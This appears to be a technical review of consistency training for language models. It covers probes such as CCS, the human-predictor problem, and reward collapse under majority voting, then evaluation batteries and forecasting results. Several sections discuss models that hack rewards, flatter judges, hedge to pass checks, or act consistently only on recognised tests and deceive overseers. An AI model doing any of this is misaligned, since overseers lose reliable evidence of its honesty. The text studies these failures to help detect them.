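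Irpan and colleagues worked with ordinary assistants, whose clean answers were mostly sound, but Africa and Mani worked with models that they had already made sycophantic. They explain that these models' clean answers were often sycophantic too. They don't test this explanation directly, and it leaves unclear how a model could be sycophantic on a clean prompt like their printed example, which asks for a greatest common divisor without suggesting an answer to agree with. Any damage to the models' general ability could also have contributed, since confirming an answer takes less skill than correcting it.

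Llama 3.1 8B provides further evidence that the starting model matters, because it exists both as a base model and as an assistant trained to follow instructions. On average, the five labelling methods increased sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base model and changed it by −0.2 points in the assistant. Developers may therefore see little increase in sycophancy if they apply consistency training to a finished assistant, but the risk is greater if they apply it earlier. In either case, Africa and Mani recommend correcting sycophancy first and testing the model again afterwards.

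Consistency training can also worsen a fault it doesn't target. The StrongREJECT benchmark measures how far a model complies with harmful requests. The model organisms' average score rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 afterwards, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. In their main text, Africa and Mani treat the rise as more harmful compliance, which fits what the benchmark measures. In one appendix, however, they treat a higher score as safer and describe the rise as an improvement.

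It is unclear how far these results apply to faults that arise by accident. Africa and Mani created the sycophantic models with about 20 training examples, and a fault that develops over months of ordinary training may be either more stable or less stable. Another limitation is that language models judged many of the answers. None of the experiments included a model that hides its goals from its developers. Africa and Mani expect such scheming to be a coherent fault, the kind that consistency training strengthened in their experiments.

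## How a model can pass the tests without being right

A model can pass every consistency test and still be wrong. Many sets of answers may satisfy the rules, and training may pick one that has nothing to do with truth. The model may answer from somebody else's point of view. A reward for agreement may teach it to agree with itself whatever the question is. It may also learn what satisfies the checker, or behave well only when it recognises a test. Experiments have shown models learning the wrong feature, and have shown them collapsing when agreement is the reward. Support for the other cases comes mainly from argument.

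### Rules that many answers satisfy

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to read what a language model knows from its activations instead of its text. A model that imitates people can repeat their misconceptions, and one that learns to please raters can write falsehoods that the raters don't notice. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), leaves the model unchanged and trains only a small probe on its activations:

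1. Turn each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could simply detect the last word.
4. Train the probe to turn the activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the two statements are true.

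The loss has two terms:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss is the negation test. The second rewards confidence, to rule out answering 0.5 to everything. If the probe gives a statement 0.9 and its negation 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while giving both 0.5 makes it 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The confidence term would not work alone, because a probe could reduce it to zero by giving both statements 0, which would raise the first term to 1.

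Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one label, and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also put questions with wrong answers before the prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, because the model behaved similarly when the added questions had correct answers. The result is therefore not clear evidence that the model represented correct answers it didn't give.

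Burns and colleagues assumed that few features of a model's activations behave as truth does. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the loss doesn't distinguish truth from any other yes/no property of a question. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if the question contains the letter z, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 if it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, although its output depends only on whether the question contains a z.

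This proves that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. A linear probe can't express every property, and the truth might be the easiest one to find. But the proof is about the loss, so it also holds when the trainer updates the whole model, which can express far more properties than a probe can.

Farquhar and colleagues then showed that training does find other properties. They used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In one experiment they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word every time. Others did not, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

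In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced a character called Alice and stated her opinion of the review, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. In a model further trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

In another experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt never included Alice's opinion on that text. Its worked examples showed Alice getting the topic wrong whenever it was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. These probes still did well on other topics, so they had not simply failed to learn the task. Two simpler methods that ignore consistency, one looking for the main direction of variation and the other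 for clusters, mostly gave the right topic.

A simpler method is almost as accurate as CCS, which also casts doubt on how much the consistency rule contributes. In the original experiments by Burns and colleagues, taking the main direction of variation in the differences between paired activations gave 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also agreed on individual questions more often than expected from their accuracies. Both seem to find whatever is most prominent in the activations, which is often the truth when nobody has added a distraction.

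Later work has fixed some of CCS's weaknesses. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, rewrite CCS as an eigenproblem, a standard calculation with an exact solution. This version performs about as well as the original and doesn't depend on random starting weights, so probes no longer disagree from run to run, but the solution can still be the wrong feature. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tackles distractions by normalising activations within clusters. If all the "Banana" prompts form one cluster and all the "Shed" prompts another, subtracting each cluster's average removes the difference between them. This normalisation should work less well when the distraction doesn't form separate clusters.

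The problem also affects newer methods. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several ways of getting labels from a model without supervision, along with methods that train on easy labelled cases to generalise to hard ones. Prominent features other than truth reduced the accuracy of all of them. When the researchers asked for labels of sexual explicitness on a collection of online comments, the labels from every method except one matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better. Sycophancy interfered with the methods more than punctuation or grammatical tense did, perhaps because it is more prominent in the model. This is unwelcome because agreement with the user is the kind of feature that consistency training is supposed to remove.

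A model that passes the tests without being right typically has a low loss but gives answers that change with the starting weights or an unimportant part of the prompt. On questions about common misconceptions, Farquhar and colleagues found that telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally made the methods more accurate. Stable answers are still weak evidence of correctness, because a prominent distraction can produce them too. Farquhar and colleagues recommend planting a distraction and checking whether the method picks it up. A few reliable labels also help. For example, if the method has learned Alice's opinions instead of the truth, and she is right half the time at random, the probability that her opinions match ten known answers is only 1 in 1,024. Labels can't rule out a distraction that differs from the truth only on questions for which nobody has labels.

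### Someone else's beliefs

Farquhar and colleagues expect methods with more consistency rules to avoid distractions such as "Banana", but not to solve the general problem. A language model has to predict text by people with many different beliefs, so it probably represents what political groups, cultures and famous people think. A person's beliefs are mostly consistent, so answers that report them can pass the same tests as the truth. Burns suggested in 2022 that there might be so few features of this kind that researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few.

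Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with Alice suggest, but don't establish, that the model was representing her beliefs. As they point out, when the prompt states her opinion, a probe can succeed by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end.

The main concern is that the model will report the beliefs of the person who supplies the labels. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described this problem in 2021 in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. Suppose a developer trains a model both to make money and to answer questions about the world. People write the training answers, but only for questions they can answer reliably. The developer hopes for an honest answerer, which reports what the model has learned. If the model buys a stock because it predicts a merger, it should mention the merger when asked. But a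 model that predicts what a person would answer does equally well on the training questions. The two differ only on questions that people would get wrong, which are the ones where the developer most needs the model.

Labelling mistakes favour the human-predictor. Suppose people label 1,000 questions and get 30 wrong. A perfectly honest answerer matches 970 labels, while a perfect human-predictor matches all 1,000. Consistency training often uses labelled data as an anchor to prevent constant answers, but this anchor can also pull the model towards the labellers' beliefs.

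The human-predictor may also be easier to learn. Christiano notes that a model that already has to predict people for its task can reuse that ability to answer questions, but to answer honestly it may need to learn how to translate its own concepts into ordinary language.

### Whether a battery can detect a human-predictor

A related post, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, defines an idealised human who sees some observations, updates by Bayes' rule and answers from the result. If ω is everything the person has observed and k is the further facts that only the model knows, the human-predictor answers P(A | ω) and the honest answerer answers P(A | ω, k). Both are ordinary conditional probabilities, so both obey every rule of probability, including those for negation and implication and Bayes' rule, and nobody can make a Dutch book against either one.

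For example, suppose a camera shows a diamond on a pedestal, but the model knows that a thief has taken the diamond and faked the picture. These could be the answers:

| Statement | Human-predictor | Honest answerer |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is on the pedestal | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The diamond is not on the pedestal | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| A thief has taken the diamond | 0.008 | 0.98 |

Each column passes both the negation test and the implication test from "a thief has taken it" to "it is not on the pedestal". Adding more logical rules wouldn't help, no matter how many questions the battery contains.

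Real people are less consistent than this. If they give a claim a probability of 0.7 in one wording and 0.5 in another, a model that accurately predicts their answers fails the paraphrase test. Consistency training would then discourage the model from predicting people's actual answers. The model could pass by reporting what it has learned about the claim, or by predicting what the same people would say after resolving their contradictions. The second change may be much smaller, since the model only has to make the answers it already gives consistent. No experiment has shown which of the two training would favour. Consistency tests can therefore expose a model that imitates people's inconsistent answers, but not one that imitates a careful person who has seen misleading evidence.

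A battery is more likely to catch a human-predictor if some of its tests compare the model's answers with its actions. If the model buys shares in a company but gives a merger a probability of 0.02, its answer conflicts with its action, which wouldn't happen with the honest answerer. The test works only if the checker can work out what buying the shares implies and the person whose answers are being predicted doesn't know about the purchase. Someone who saw it might also infer the merger, and the human-predictor would then report it. The test can't detect knowledge that never affects an action anyone can interpret.

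The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, suggest another signal. If two situations produce identical camera footage but the diamond is present in only one, the human-predictor gives the same answers in both, while the honest answerer distinguishes them, so a trainer might reward answers that vary more. But the reward doesn't depend on what the answers vary with. A model could earn it by predicting a different imaginary observer each time, or by varying details that have nothing to do with the diamond.

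### A consistency test as the remedy

Christiano also proposed using a consistency test to make honest answers easier to learn, which Evan Hubinger analysed in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. The model has two outputs, one for its honest answer and one for the answer it predicts a person would give. Training favours models whose two outputs agree on questions that people answer reliably.

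The argument for this compares description lengths. Suppose it takes 5,000 bits to specify how to translate the model's concepts into ordinary language, and only 500 bits to specify how to look up what the predicted person would say. A learning process biased towards short descriptions then favours the human-predictor by 4,500 bits. But if the two outputs must agree, the translation rules also determine how the predicted person uses language, so that needs no separate description. In the best case this saves the full 5,000 bits. The model with both outputs then needs 5,000 + 500 − 5,000 = 500 bits beyond its knowledge of the world, the same as the human-predictor alone. Requiring agreement would remove the human-predictor's advantage without giving honesty an advantage.

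Hubinger finds several ways a model can save bits without being honest. If the trainer checks agreement only on the training data, a model can use the check to save bits elsewhere, for example by building in the condition that one part of each input predicts another. That condition may already determine much of how people use language, so agreement would save few additional bits.

Checking agreement on all possible inputs avoids this problem but creates another. People can't answer every question, so the test has to exempt questions that the predicted person wouldn't understand. A model can exploit the exemption by representing the person as understanding nothing, so that every question is exempt and the two outputs never have to agree. Any "if A, then B" rule has this weakness, because it is satisfied whenever A is false. Hubinger calls the problem "humans with rocks for brains" and considers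 it basically fatal to this version of the proposal. He suggests limiting the test to basic facts, provided they can be defined without referring to the model's representation of a person.

A model can also change its picture of people so that difficult situations never arise. For instance, it might assume that nobody chooses to live for a million years, so it doesn't have to work out how such a person would answer. Christiano suggested a stop-gradient on the honest output to keep training from making the outputs agree by simplifying the world they describe. In Hubinger's analysis of a related procedure, this makes such evasions harder by a factor of two but doesn't rule them out.

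These arguments concern idealised learners, and neither researcher trained a model to test them. Real training may not prefer short descriptions as the researchers assume. The arguments are useful to a trainer because they show that a test can fail through the world the model imagines as well as through the answers it gives.

A human-predictor errs only on questions that people get wrong, and ordinary labels can't reveal those errors. To expose them, the trainer can add questions that a more careful investigation has resolved, for instance with a second camera that the ordinary labellers never see. Suppose the trainer adds 100 such questions to the 1,000 above, and ordinary labellers would get all 100 wrong. The honest answerer now matches 1,070 of 1,100 answers and the predictor of ordinary labellers only 1,000. But a model that predicts whatever each labelling process will produce still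 matches all 1,100. Better labels make the person or process that a model would have to imitate more reliable, and possibly harder to imitate, but they can't rule out imitation.

### When agreement becomes the reward

Mathematical problems with a single final answer allow a very simple consistency test, in which several attempts at the same problem should give the same result. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a method from 2025, turns this test into a reward:

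1. Sample several solutions to an unlabelled problem.
2. Take the most common final answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Give each solution a reward of 1 if it has that answer and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Use policy gradients to make the rewarded solutions more probable.

TTRL improved accuracy with no correct answers to learn from. To see how, suppose that on six of ten problems the model's most common answer is correct and comes up 40% of the time. On the other four, a wrong answer is the most common and the correct one comes up 20% of the time. A single attempt is right 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 20% = 32% of the time. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60%, although the model has learned no new mathematics and now never solves the other four problems.

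Like repeated filtering, voting amplifies whatever tendency the model already has. If there are only two plausible answers and the model gives the correct one 60% of the time, training it to reproduce the majority answer from five samples raises this to about 68%, and a second round raises it to 81%. If it starts at 40%, the same procedure lowers it to 32% and then to 19%. Voting helps when correct answers are more common than any particular mistake, and does harm when the model keeps making the same mistake.

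The model uses the same weights for every problem, so the real effect can be better or worse than this. Practice on one problem may improve the reasoning on another and turn a wrong majority into a right one. But shared weights also make it easy for the model to learn to give the same answer to every problem. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reported this danger in practice: accuracy rose early in training and later collapsed. The reward had stopped tracking correctness because the model could earn it by giving wrong answers confidently.

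A model has the most to gain from collapsing to a single answer on hard problems. On an easy problem, where 95% of the samples agree, the average reward can rise by at most 0.05. On a very hard problem, where the most common answer comes up 10% of the time, it can rise by 0.9. Even if the model can't solve the hard problem, it can get the full reward by writing "0" every time. The votes are also least reliable on hard problems, so a model trained on a set that is too hard will probably collapse sooner than one trained on an easier set.

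Pres and colleagues compare reinforcement learning on consistency to a cooperative game in which a separate player answers each input and the whole team gets one reward. Players who can't talk during the game can still agree on a convention beforehand, and here the shared weights provide one. Answering correctly is one possible convention, but "always write 0" earns the same reward and is easier to follow.

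A model shows warning signs of collapse when agreement approaches 100% while accuracy on a few labelled problems falls, or when the same final answer appears for unrelated problems. The reward can't be used to detect collapse, since it is highest when the collapse is complete.

One remedy is to collect the votes once, from the original model, and keep them fixed. If "0" won the vote on 2% of the problems, a model that always writes "0" would then earn an average reward of 0.02. But the original mistakes remain, as they do with a frozen teacher, so four of the ten pseudo-labels in the earlier example would still be wrong. The trainer can leave out problems where the vote was close, but this doesn't remove the model's confident mistakes.

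A model can also find a trivial way to satisfy a rule that requires different answers. Suppose a trainer asks for a problem's result and separately for the result plus 3, and requires the second answer to be 3 higher. A model that always writes "0" fails this test, but one that writes "0" to the first request and "3" to the second passes, whatever the problem is. As with the rules of probability, the extra test only makes the trivial solution slightly more complicated, and labelled problems remain the best protection.

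### Pleasing the checker

For longer answers, the trainer usually needs a judge to decide whether they are consistent with each other. Pres and colleagues list three options: fitting a reward model to human judgements of consistency, asking a language model for a score, or measuring how probable one answer is given the others. The judge can share its weights with the model in training, which Pres and colleagues call a stronger form of self-consistency. But the judge then has the same blind spots as the model.

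A model can satisfy each kind of judge by means other than consistency. The simplest is to commit to nothing. Suppose one user asks whether to pay off a mortgage early and another asks whether to invest the money instead. If the model tells both that it depends on their circumstances, no judge will find a contradiction. Pres and colleagues recommend an anchor partly to prevent such overcautious behaviour. When a model uses this strategy, its answers become less specific as the violation falls. A trainer can measure this by asking a separate judge to guess the question from the answer, or by counting the concrete claims in each answer.

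A model can also pass by changing its style. In *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI*, ryan_greenblatt (2021) considered training a model to give answers that a copy of itself would judge truthful. This needs no labels, but he thought the model would probably learn to write in a way that looked truthful to itself. He expected little improvement in actual truthfulness and was unsure whether any improvement would extend beyond the training questions. He had no results at the time. One reader replied that similar experiments, many of them unpublished, had helped.

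Depending on what the judge rewards, a model may gain more approval by changing its style than by correcting its answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the judge approves 80% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 65%. If the model adds impressive references to every answer, the judge might approve 95% of the correct answers and 85% of the wrong ones, which raises the rate to 90%. Getting every answer right without adding references would raise the rate only to 80%, and would be much harder.

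Using human judges doesn't solve this problem. Pres and colleagues warn that training on human judgements of consistency has the usual problems of human feedback, including reward hacking and strategic compliance, in which a model goes along with its training for its own reasons. The risk may be greater when people judge explanations, because a plausible explanation can persuade them even if it doesn't describe what the model did. Pres and colleagues conclude that trainers should use human feedback sparingly and not treat it as the gold standard.

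The best remedy is to use a program instead of a judge for checks such as adding two probabilities or comparing two final answers, because persuasive wording can't change the program's result. Where a judge is needed, a second judge that plays no part in the reward can score a sample of the same answers. If the training judge's scores keep rising and the second judge's don't, the model is probably learning the training judge's biases. Two language models trained on similar data may share some of those biases, so people should also read part of the sample.

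### Behaving well only on tests

A model can also be consistent only on the battery. Tests made from templates tend to be short and tidy, while real users write long messages with mistakes and attachments. If the model can tell the two apart, it can get a low consistency loss without changing how it treats ordinary users. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training never measures violations outside the battery, so a model that has learned a narrow habit gets the same loss as one that has become consistent in general.

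A model with goals of its own would have a reason to do this deliberately. It could give its overseers a consistent and harmless account of itself during tests and behave differently when it judged that nobody was checking. Pres and colleagues accept that consistent behaviour and explanations don't by themselves guarantee honesty, but they have two replies.

One argument is that a large and varied enough set of tests makes deception harder to keep up. A false story has to fit everything else the model says, and the number of possible contradictions grows quickly, from 45 pairs among ten statements to 4,950 among a hundred. Tests that compare a model's account of itself with its behaviour can also catch lies.

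The other is that a model trained to describe its behaviour faithfully might report its deceptive intent when asked, which would save the auditor a long search for prompts that reveal it. Pres and colleagues cite one recorded case of a model reporting its own misalignment. They also propose training a model to write prompts that would make it break a given rule. The trainer could then add these prompts to the model's training as cases where it must follow the rule. If the model makes a real effort to find its weaknesses, this would extend the battery to situations that people had not thought of.

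A large, varied set of consistency tests is most effective against a liar who has to invent a story piece by piece. It is much less effective against a human-predictor, which answers from its picture of what a person believes and so gets a coherent story without extra work. The tests also become less informative once they are used for training. A contradiction between two of the model's statements shows an auditor that something is wrong, but penalising it in training may produce either an honest model or one whose false statements now agree. Passing the same tests after training is therefore much weaker evidence of honesty than passing them before, so an auditor needs test families that the trainer held back.

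Pres and colleagues also worry that their own proposal could help a model recognise when it is being tested. A model could in principle pass a huge set of tests by memorising many separate pairs of behaviour and description. But as the tests cover more situations and longer periods, it becomes more efficient to learn one stable representation of what it is, how it tends to act and how others treat it. This self-model could help it describe itself accurately, but could also let it apply general knowledge about how developers train and test AI systems to its present situation, and so recognise a test. A model that behaved consistently but unsafely could use this knowledge to anticipate oversight and pursue its aims more effectively.

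A richer battery of tests would then have two opposing effects, making a lie harder to maintain but also helping the model to recognise when it needs one. Pres and colleagues don't regard this concern as decisive. They expect models that describe themselves reliably to be easier to oversee, and they want developers to test any model trained this way for deception, awareness of its situation and unintended goals. They report no experiments on either the expected benefit or the concern.

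A trainer can make tests harder to recognise by building them from ordinary use. Two users often ask about the same matter days apart, in their own words and with different opinions. If the developer has permission to use such conversations, a checker can compare the answers afterwards, and neither conversation contains any sign of a test. A much higher violation rate there than on the test battery would show that the training hadn't carried over, but not why, since deliberate deception and a habit tied to the wording of the templates would produce the same gap.

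## Checking whether the training worked

A falling consistency loss shows only that the model does better on the tests it trains on. To find out what else has changed, the trainer needs five further checks. Each one compares the trained model with the original on the same questions:

| Check | Failure it detects | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh tests from the trained families | The model memorised particular questions | It learned only the trained rules |
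| Whole families kept out of training | It learned only the trained rules | Its answers fit together but are wrong |
| A small labelled set | Its answers are wrong | Errors on questions that nobody can label |
| A measure of hedging and refusal | It passes by committing to nothing | Confident mistakes |
| Behaviour audits before and after | Training changed its conduct elsewhere | Faults that nobody thought to look for |

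### Fresh tests and held-out families

A fresh test needs a new claim and preferably new wording. Dragonevskiy found that training on negation also helped with a negation template the model had never seen, but part of the gain did not carry over to the new wording. If the violation is 0.02 on the training tests and 0.15 on fresh ones, the model has mostly memorised the training tests, and a wider variety of tests will help more than further training steps.

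For the second check, the trainer holds out every test of one particular rule. This rule should differ substantially from the trained ones, and uninformative answers should break it. In Dragonevskiy's first training experiment, consistency carried over to a more complex, untrained pattern in every run. But half of the runs had collapsed, and a collapsed model can pass new tests as easily as old ones.

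Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues provide a ready-made battery in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. It has ten rules, including negation, paraphrase, implication and total probability. The others concern "and", "or" and conditional probabilities. A forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything passes seven of the ten. It fails, for example, on

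P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B)

because the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.5. This makes the conditional rule a good one to hold out.

Paleka and colleagues score a violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting it, using a version of this measure that penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for a claim and its negation score 0.01, their threshold for a failed test. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.057, although both pairs have sums 0.1 away from 1.

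They also examined whether repairing forecasts on one rule improves the others. GPT-4o-mini answered each question together with related ones, and a program adjusted the answers until they fitted the rule. The weights never changed, so this was not training, but it shows what can happen when someone optimises a single family. These are the results on questions drawn from news articles after four rounds of repair:

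| Average violation | No repair | Negation repaired | Paraphrase repaired | Total probability repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Total probability | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| Conditional rule | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.040 |
| All ten rules | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Squared forecast error | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

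Repairing negation doubled the violation of the conditional rule and made the forecasts less accurate. Violations increased for all three rules that a forecaster would break by always answering 0.5, which hints that the repairs moved forecasts towards 0.5. However, violations also increased for two rules that such a forecaster would satisfy.

Repairing total probability worked much better, lowering both the average violation on all ten rules and the forecast error. But the share of negation tests above the failure threshold rose from 43% to 53%, so a trainer should check both the average violation and the failure rate. Paleka and colleagues conclude that repairing one rule doesn't reliably improve the others or the forecasts. Some of the improvement may come from averaging, since each repair combines several answers, which cancels some of their random error. A fair control would average the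 same number of answers to the original question.

### Why labels are still necessary

If consistency scores tracked accuracy closely enough, a trainer could do without labels. Paleka and colleagues tested this with about a dozen forecasters built on models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used questions whose outcomes were already known and compared each forecaster's violations with its squared forecast error. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters made smaller errors:

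| Rule | Prediction-market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional rule | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency on the conditional rule predicted accuracy very well, but the correlation for negation changed sign between the two sets of questions. Models that do better on one task also tend to do better on others. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with forecast error, not far below the overall correlations for consistency.

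None of these forecasters had trained on the tests, and a score can stop predicting accuracy once a model is optimised against it. The negation repairs reduced negation violations by almost 90%, but the forecasts got worse. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency scores could learn to exploit them.

Newer results suggest that consistency and accuracy can improve together when the training includes outcomes. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 forecast questions using web searches. For each question, it also forecast the negation, a set of alternatives covering every outcome, and stricter or looser versions. They then fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read all the forecasts and reasoning for each group of related questions and revise the forecasts. The loss gave roughly equal weight to forecast error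 on the original questions, consistency violations, and distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts.

The test set had 1,587 questions published after the smaller model's release. This table shows the change relative to GPT-5.1's original forecasts:

| Method | Squared forecast error | Violations, probabilities that must sum to 1 | Violations, ordered probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
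| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection to the nearest consistent answers | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without fine-tuning | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The language model without fine-tuning removed every violation but made the forecasts less accurate. Averaging ten forecasts gave about two thirds of the fine-tuned model's gain in accuracy, so anyone who claims that consistency training improved a forecaster should include this control. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning, the fine-tuned model's reduction in error shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%.

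This evidence doesn't show that the model became consistent in general, because the model saw all the questions in a group at once and the tests used the same kinds of rules as the training.

Training for accuracy alone doesn't ensure consistency either. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applies Paleka and colleagues' ten rules to an 8-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on forecasting questions. After training, the bettor's profit fell by 15% overall and by 75% on one rule about "and", but the model became less consistent on negation.

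### Building the labelled set

The labels for testing a forecaster are outcomes the model can't have seen. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2026) identifies temporal leakage as a major reason to distrust results in this field. If a question closed in March and the model's training text runs to June, the model may answer correctly from memory. A search tool can also leak outcomes, so Yuan and colleagues retrieved only articles published before each question.

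The set can be small, but the trainer should compare the two models question by question. Suppose the squared error falls by 0.005 on average over 400 questions, and the individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is 0.1/√400 = 0.005, so the true average could plausibly lie between a fall of 0.015 and a rise of 0.005. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses a similar paired comparison on 965 questions. It keeps all five sampled forecasts for a question together because they are not independent evidence.

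A raw error also needs a reference point. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares each model with a forecast that always gives the base rate. If 30% of the events in a set happen, always answering 0.3 gives an error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so a model that scores 0.21 is no more accurate than the base rate.

Calibration needs to be measured separately, because accuracy can improve while confidence becomes less reliable. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) tested Laya, a model that sorts requests into categories. On one dataset, combining its answers about broad and narrow categories raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points, but also increased the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 0.046 to 0.124.

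### Hedging, refusal and false confidence

For forecasts, the simplest measure of hedging is the share of answers between 0.4 and 0.6. The trainer should also count refusals and answers that contain no usable number. If a model stops answering the hardest 10% of questions, its average error falls even though no forecast has improved. Scoring each missing answer as a forecast of 0.5 removes this advantage.

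Forecasts can also collapse towards certainty. Dragonevskiy reports that when a 7-billion-parameter model showed almost no measured incoherence, it was also nearly certain of most of its answers. Plotting all the forecasts before and after training reveals both kinds of collapse, and checking them against the labelled set shows whether the new confidence is justified.

For written advice, the trainer can ask harmless questions that have a definite answer and count how many responses give one. The measure should also include questions that call for caution, because a model that always gives a definite answer isn't an improvement.

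### Behaviour before and after

A behaviour audit covers conduct that the battery doesn't test, such as sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. This is especially important because Africa and Mani found that consistency training often strengthened sycophancy and also raised scores for harmful compliance.

The sycophancy prompts should include users who are right as well as users who are wrong. Harmful requests need a set of harmless ones that look similar. Whoever judges the responses shouldn't know which model wrote them.

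Measuring a change in a rare fault takes many prompts. If the rate of a fault doubles from 5% to 10%, an audit with 200 prompts would find about 10 cases before training and 20 after, which is only borderline evidence of a change. With 1,000 prompts, the counts would be about 50 and 100, which is clear evidence. Finding no cases in 300 independent prompts only suggests that the rate is below 1%.

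### Separating noise from incoherence

A coherent model can fail consistency tests because its answers vary slightly with the wording. Suppose two answers from such a model vary independently around the right value, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.05 ≈ 0.071. If the variation is normally distributed, the average gap between the answers is 0.071 × √(2/π) ≈ 0.056.

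Averaging four independent answers to each question halves this noise floor to 0.028. The floor also depends on the consistency rule being tested. An implication test counts errors in only one direction, so without averaging, the average violation is 0.028 if the two statements are equally probable and almost zero if their probabilities are far apart.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separates this noise from incoherence that persists when the wording changes. The tests use the rule of total probability, but the model has to infer one of the facts from evidence. In one example, newspapers disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt lists how often each was right in the past. From this, the chance that one of them, the Gazette, is a careful source is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless, which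 gives

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

The model answers each part in a separate conversation and also estimates the chance of closure directly. The residual r is the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the answer obtained by combining the parts, where the log-odds of p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to a gap of about 2.5 percentage points.

Potash asks some of the questions in three wordings and then computes

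noise² = average over questions of the variance of r across wordings

persistent residual² = average over questions of (mean r)² − noise²/3

The subtraction is necessary because the mean of three noisy values still contains a third of the noise variance.

Suppose two questions are each asked in three wordings. The first gives residuals of 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, and the second gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. Both residuals are 0.3 on the first wording, but across all three wordings the first question's residuals average 0 with a variance of 0.07, while the second's average 0.3 with a variance of 0.01. Averaging the two variances gives a noise variance of 0.04. The squared persistent residual is then (0 + 0.09)/2 − 0.04/3 ≈ 0.032, so the persistent residual is about 0.18, and it comes entirely from the second question.

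Potash tested seven frontier models, none of them trained for this purpose as far as is known. All the values are in log-odds, and the last two columns give the average error of the direct answer against the true probability:

| Model | Average size of r | Noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Error, r up to 0.1 | Error, r above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.25 | 0.56 |
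| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.24 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.41 | 1.68 |
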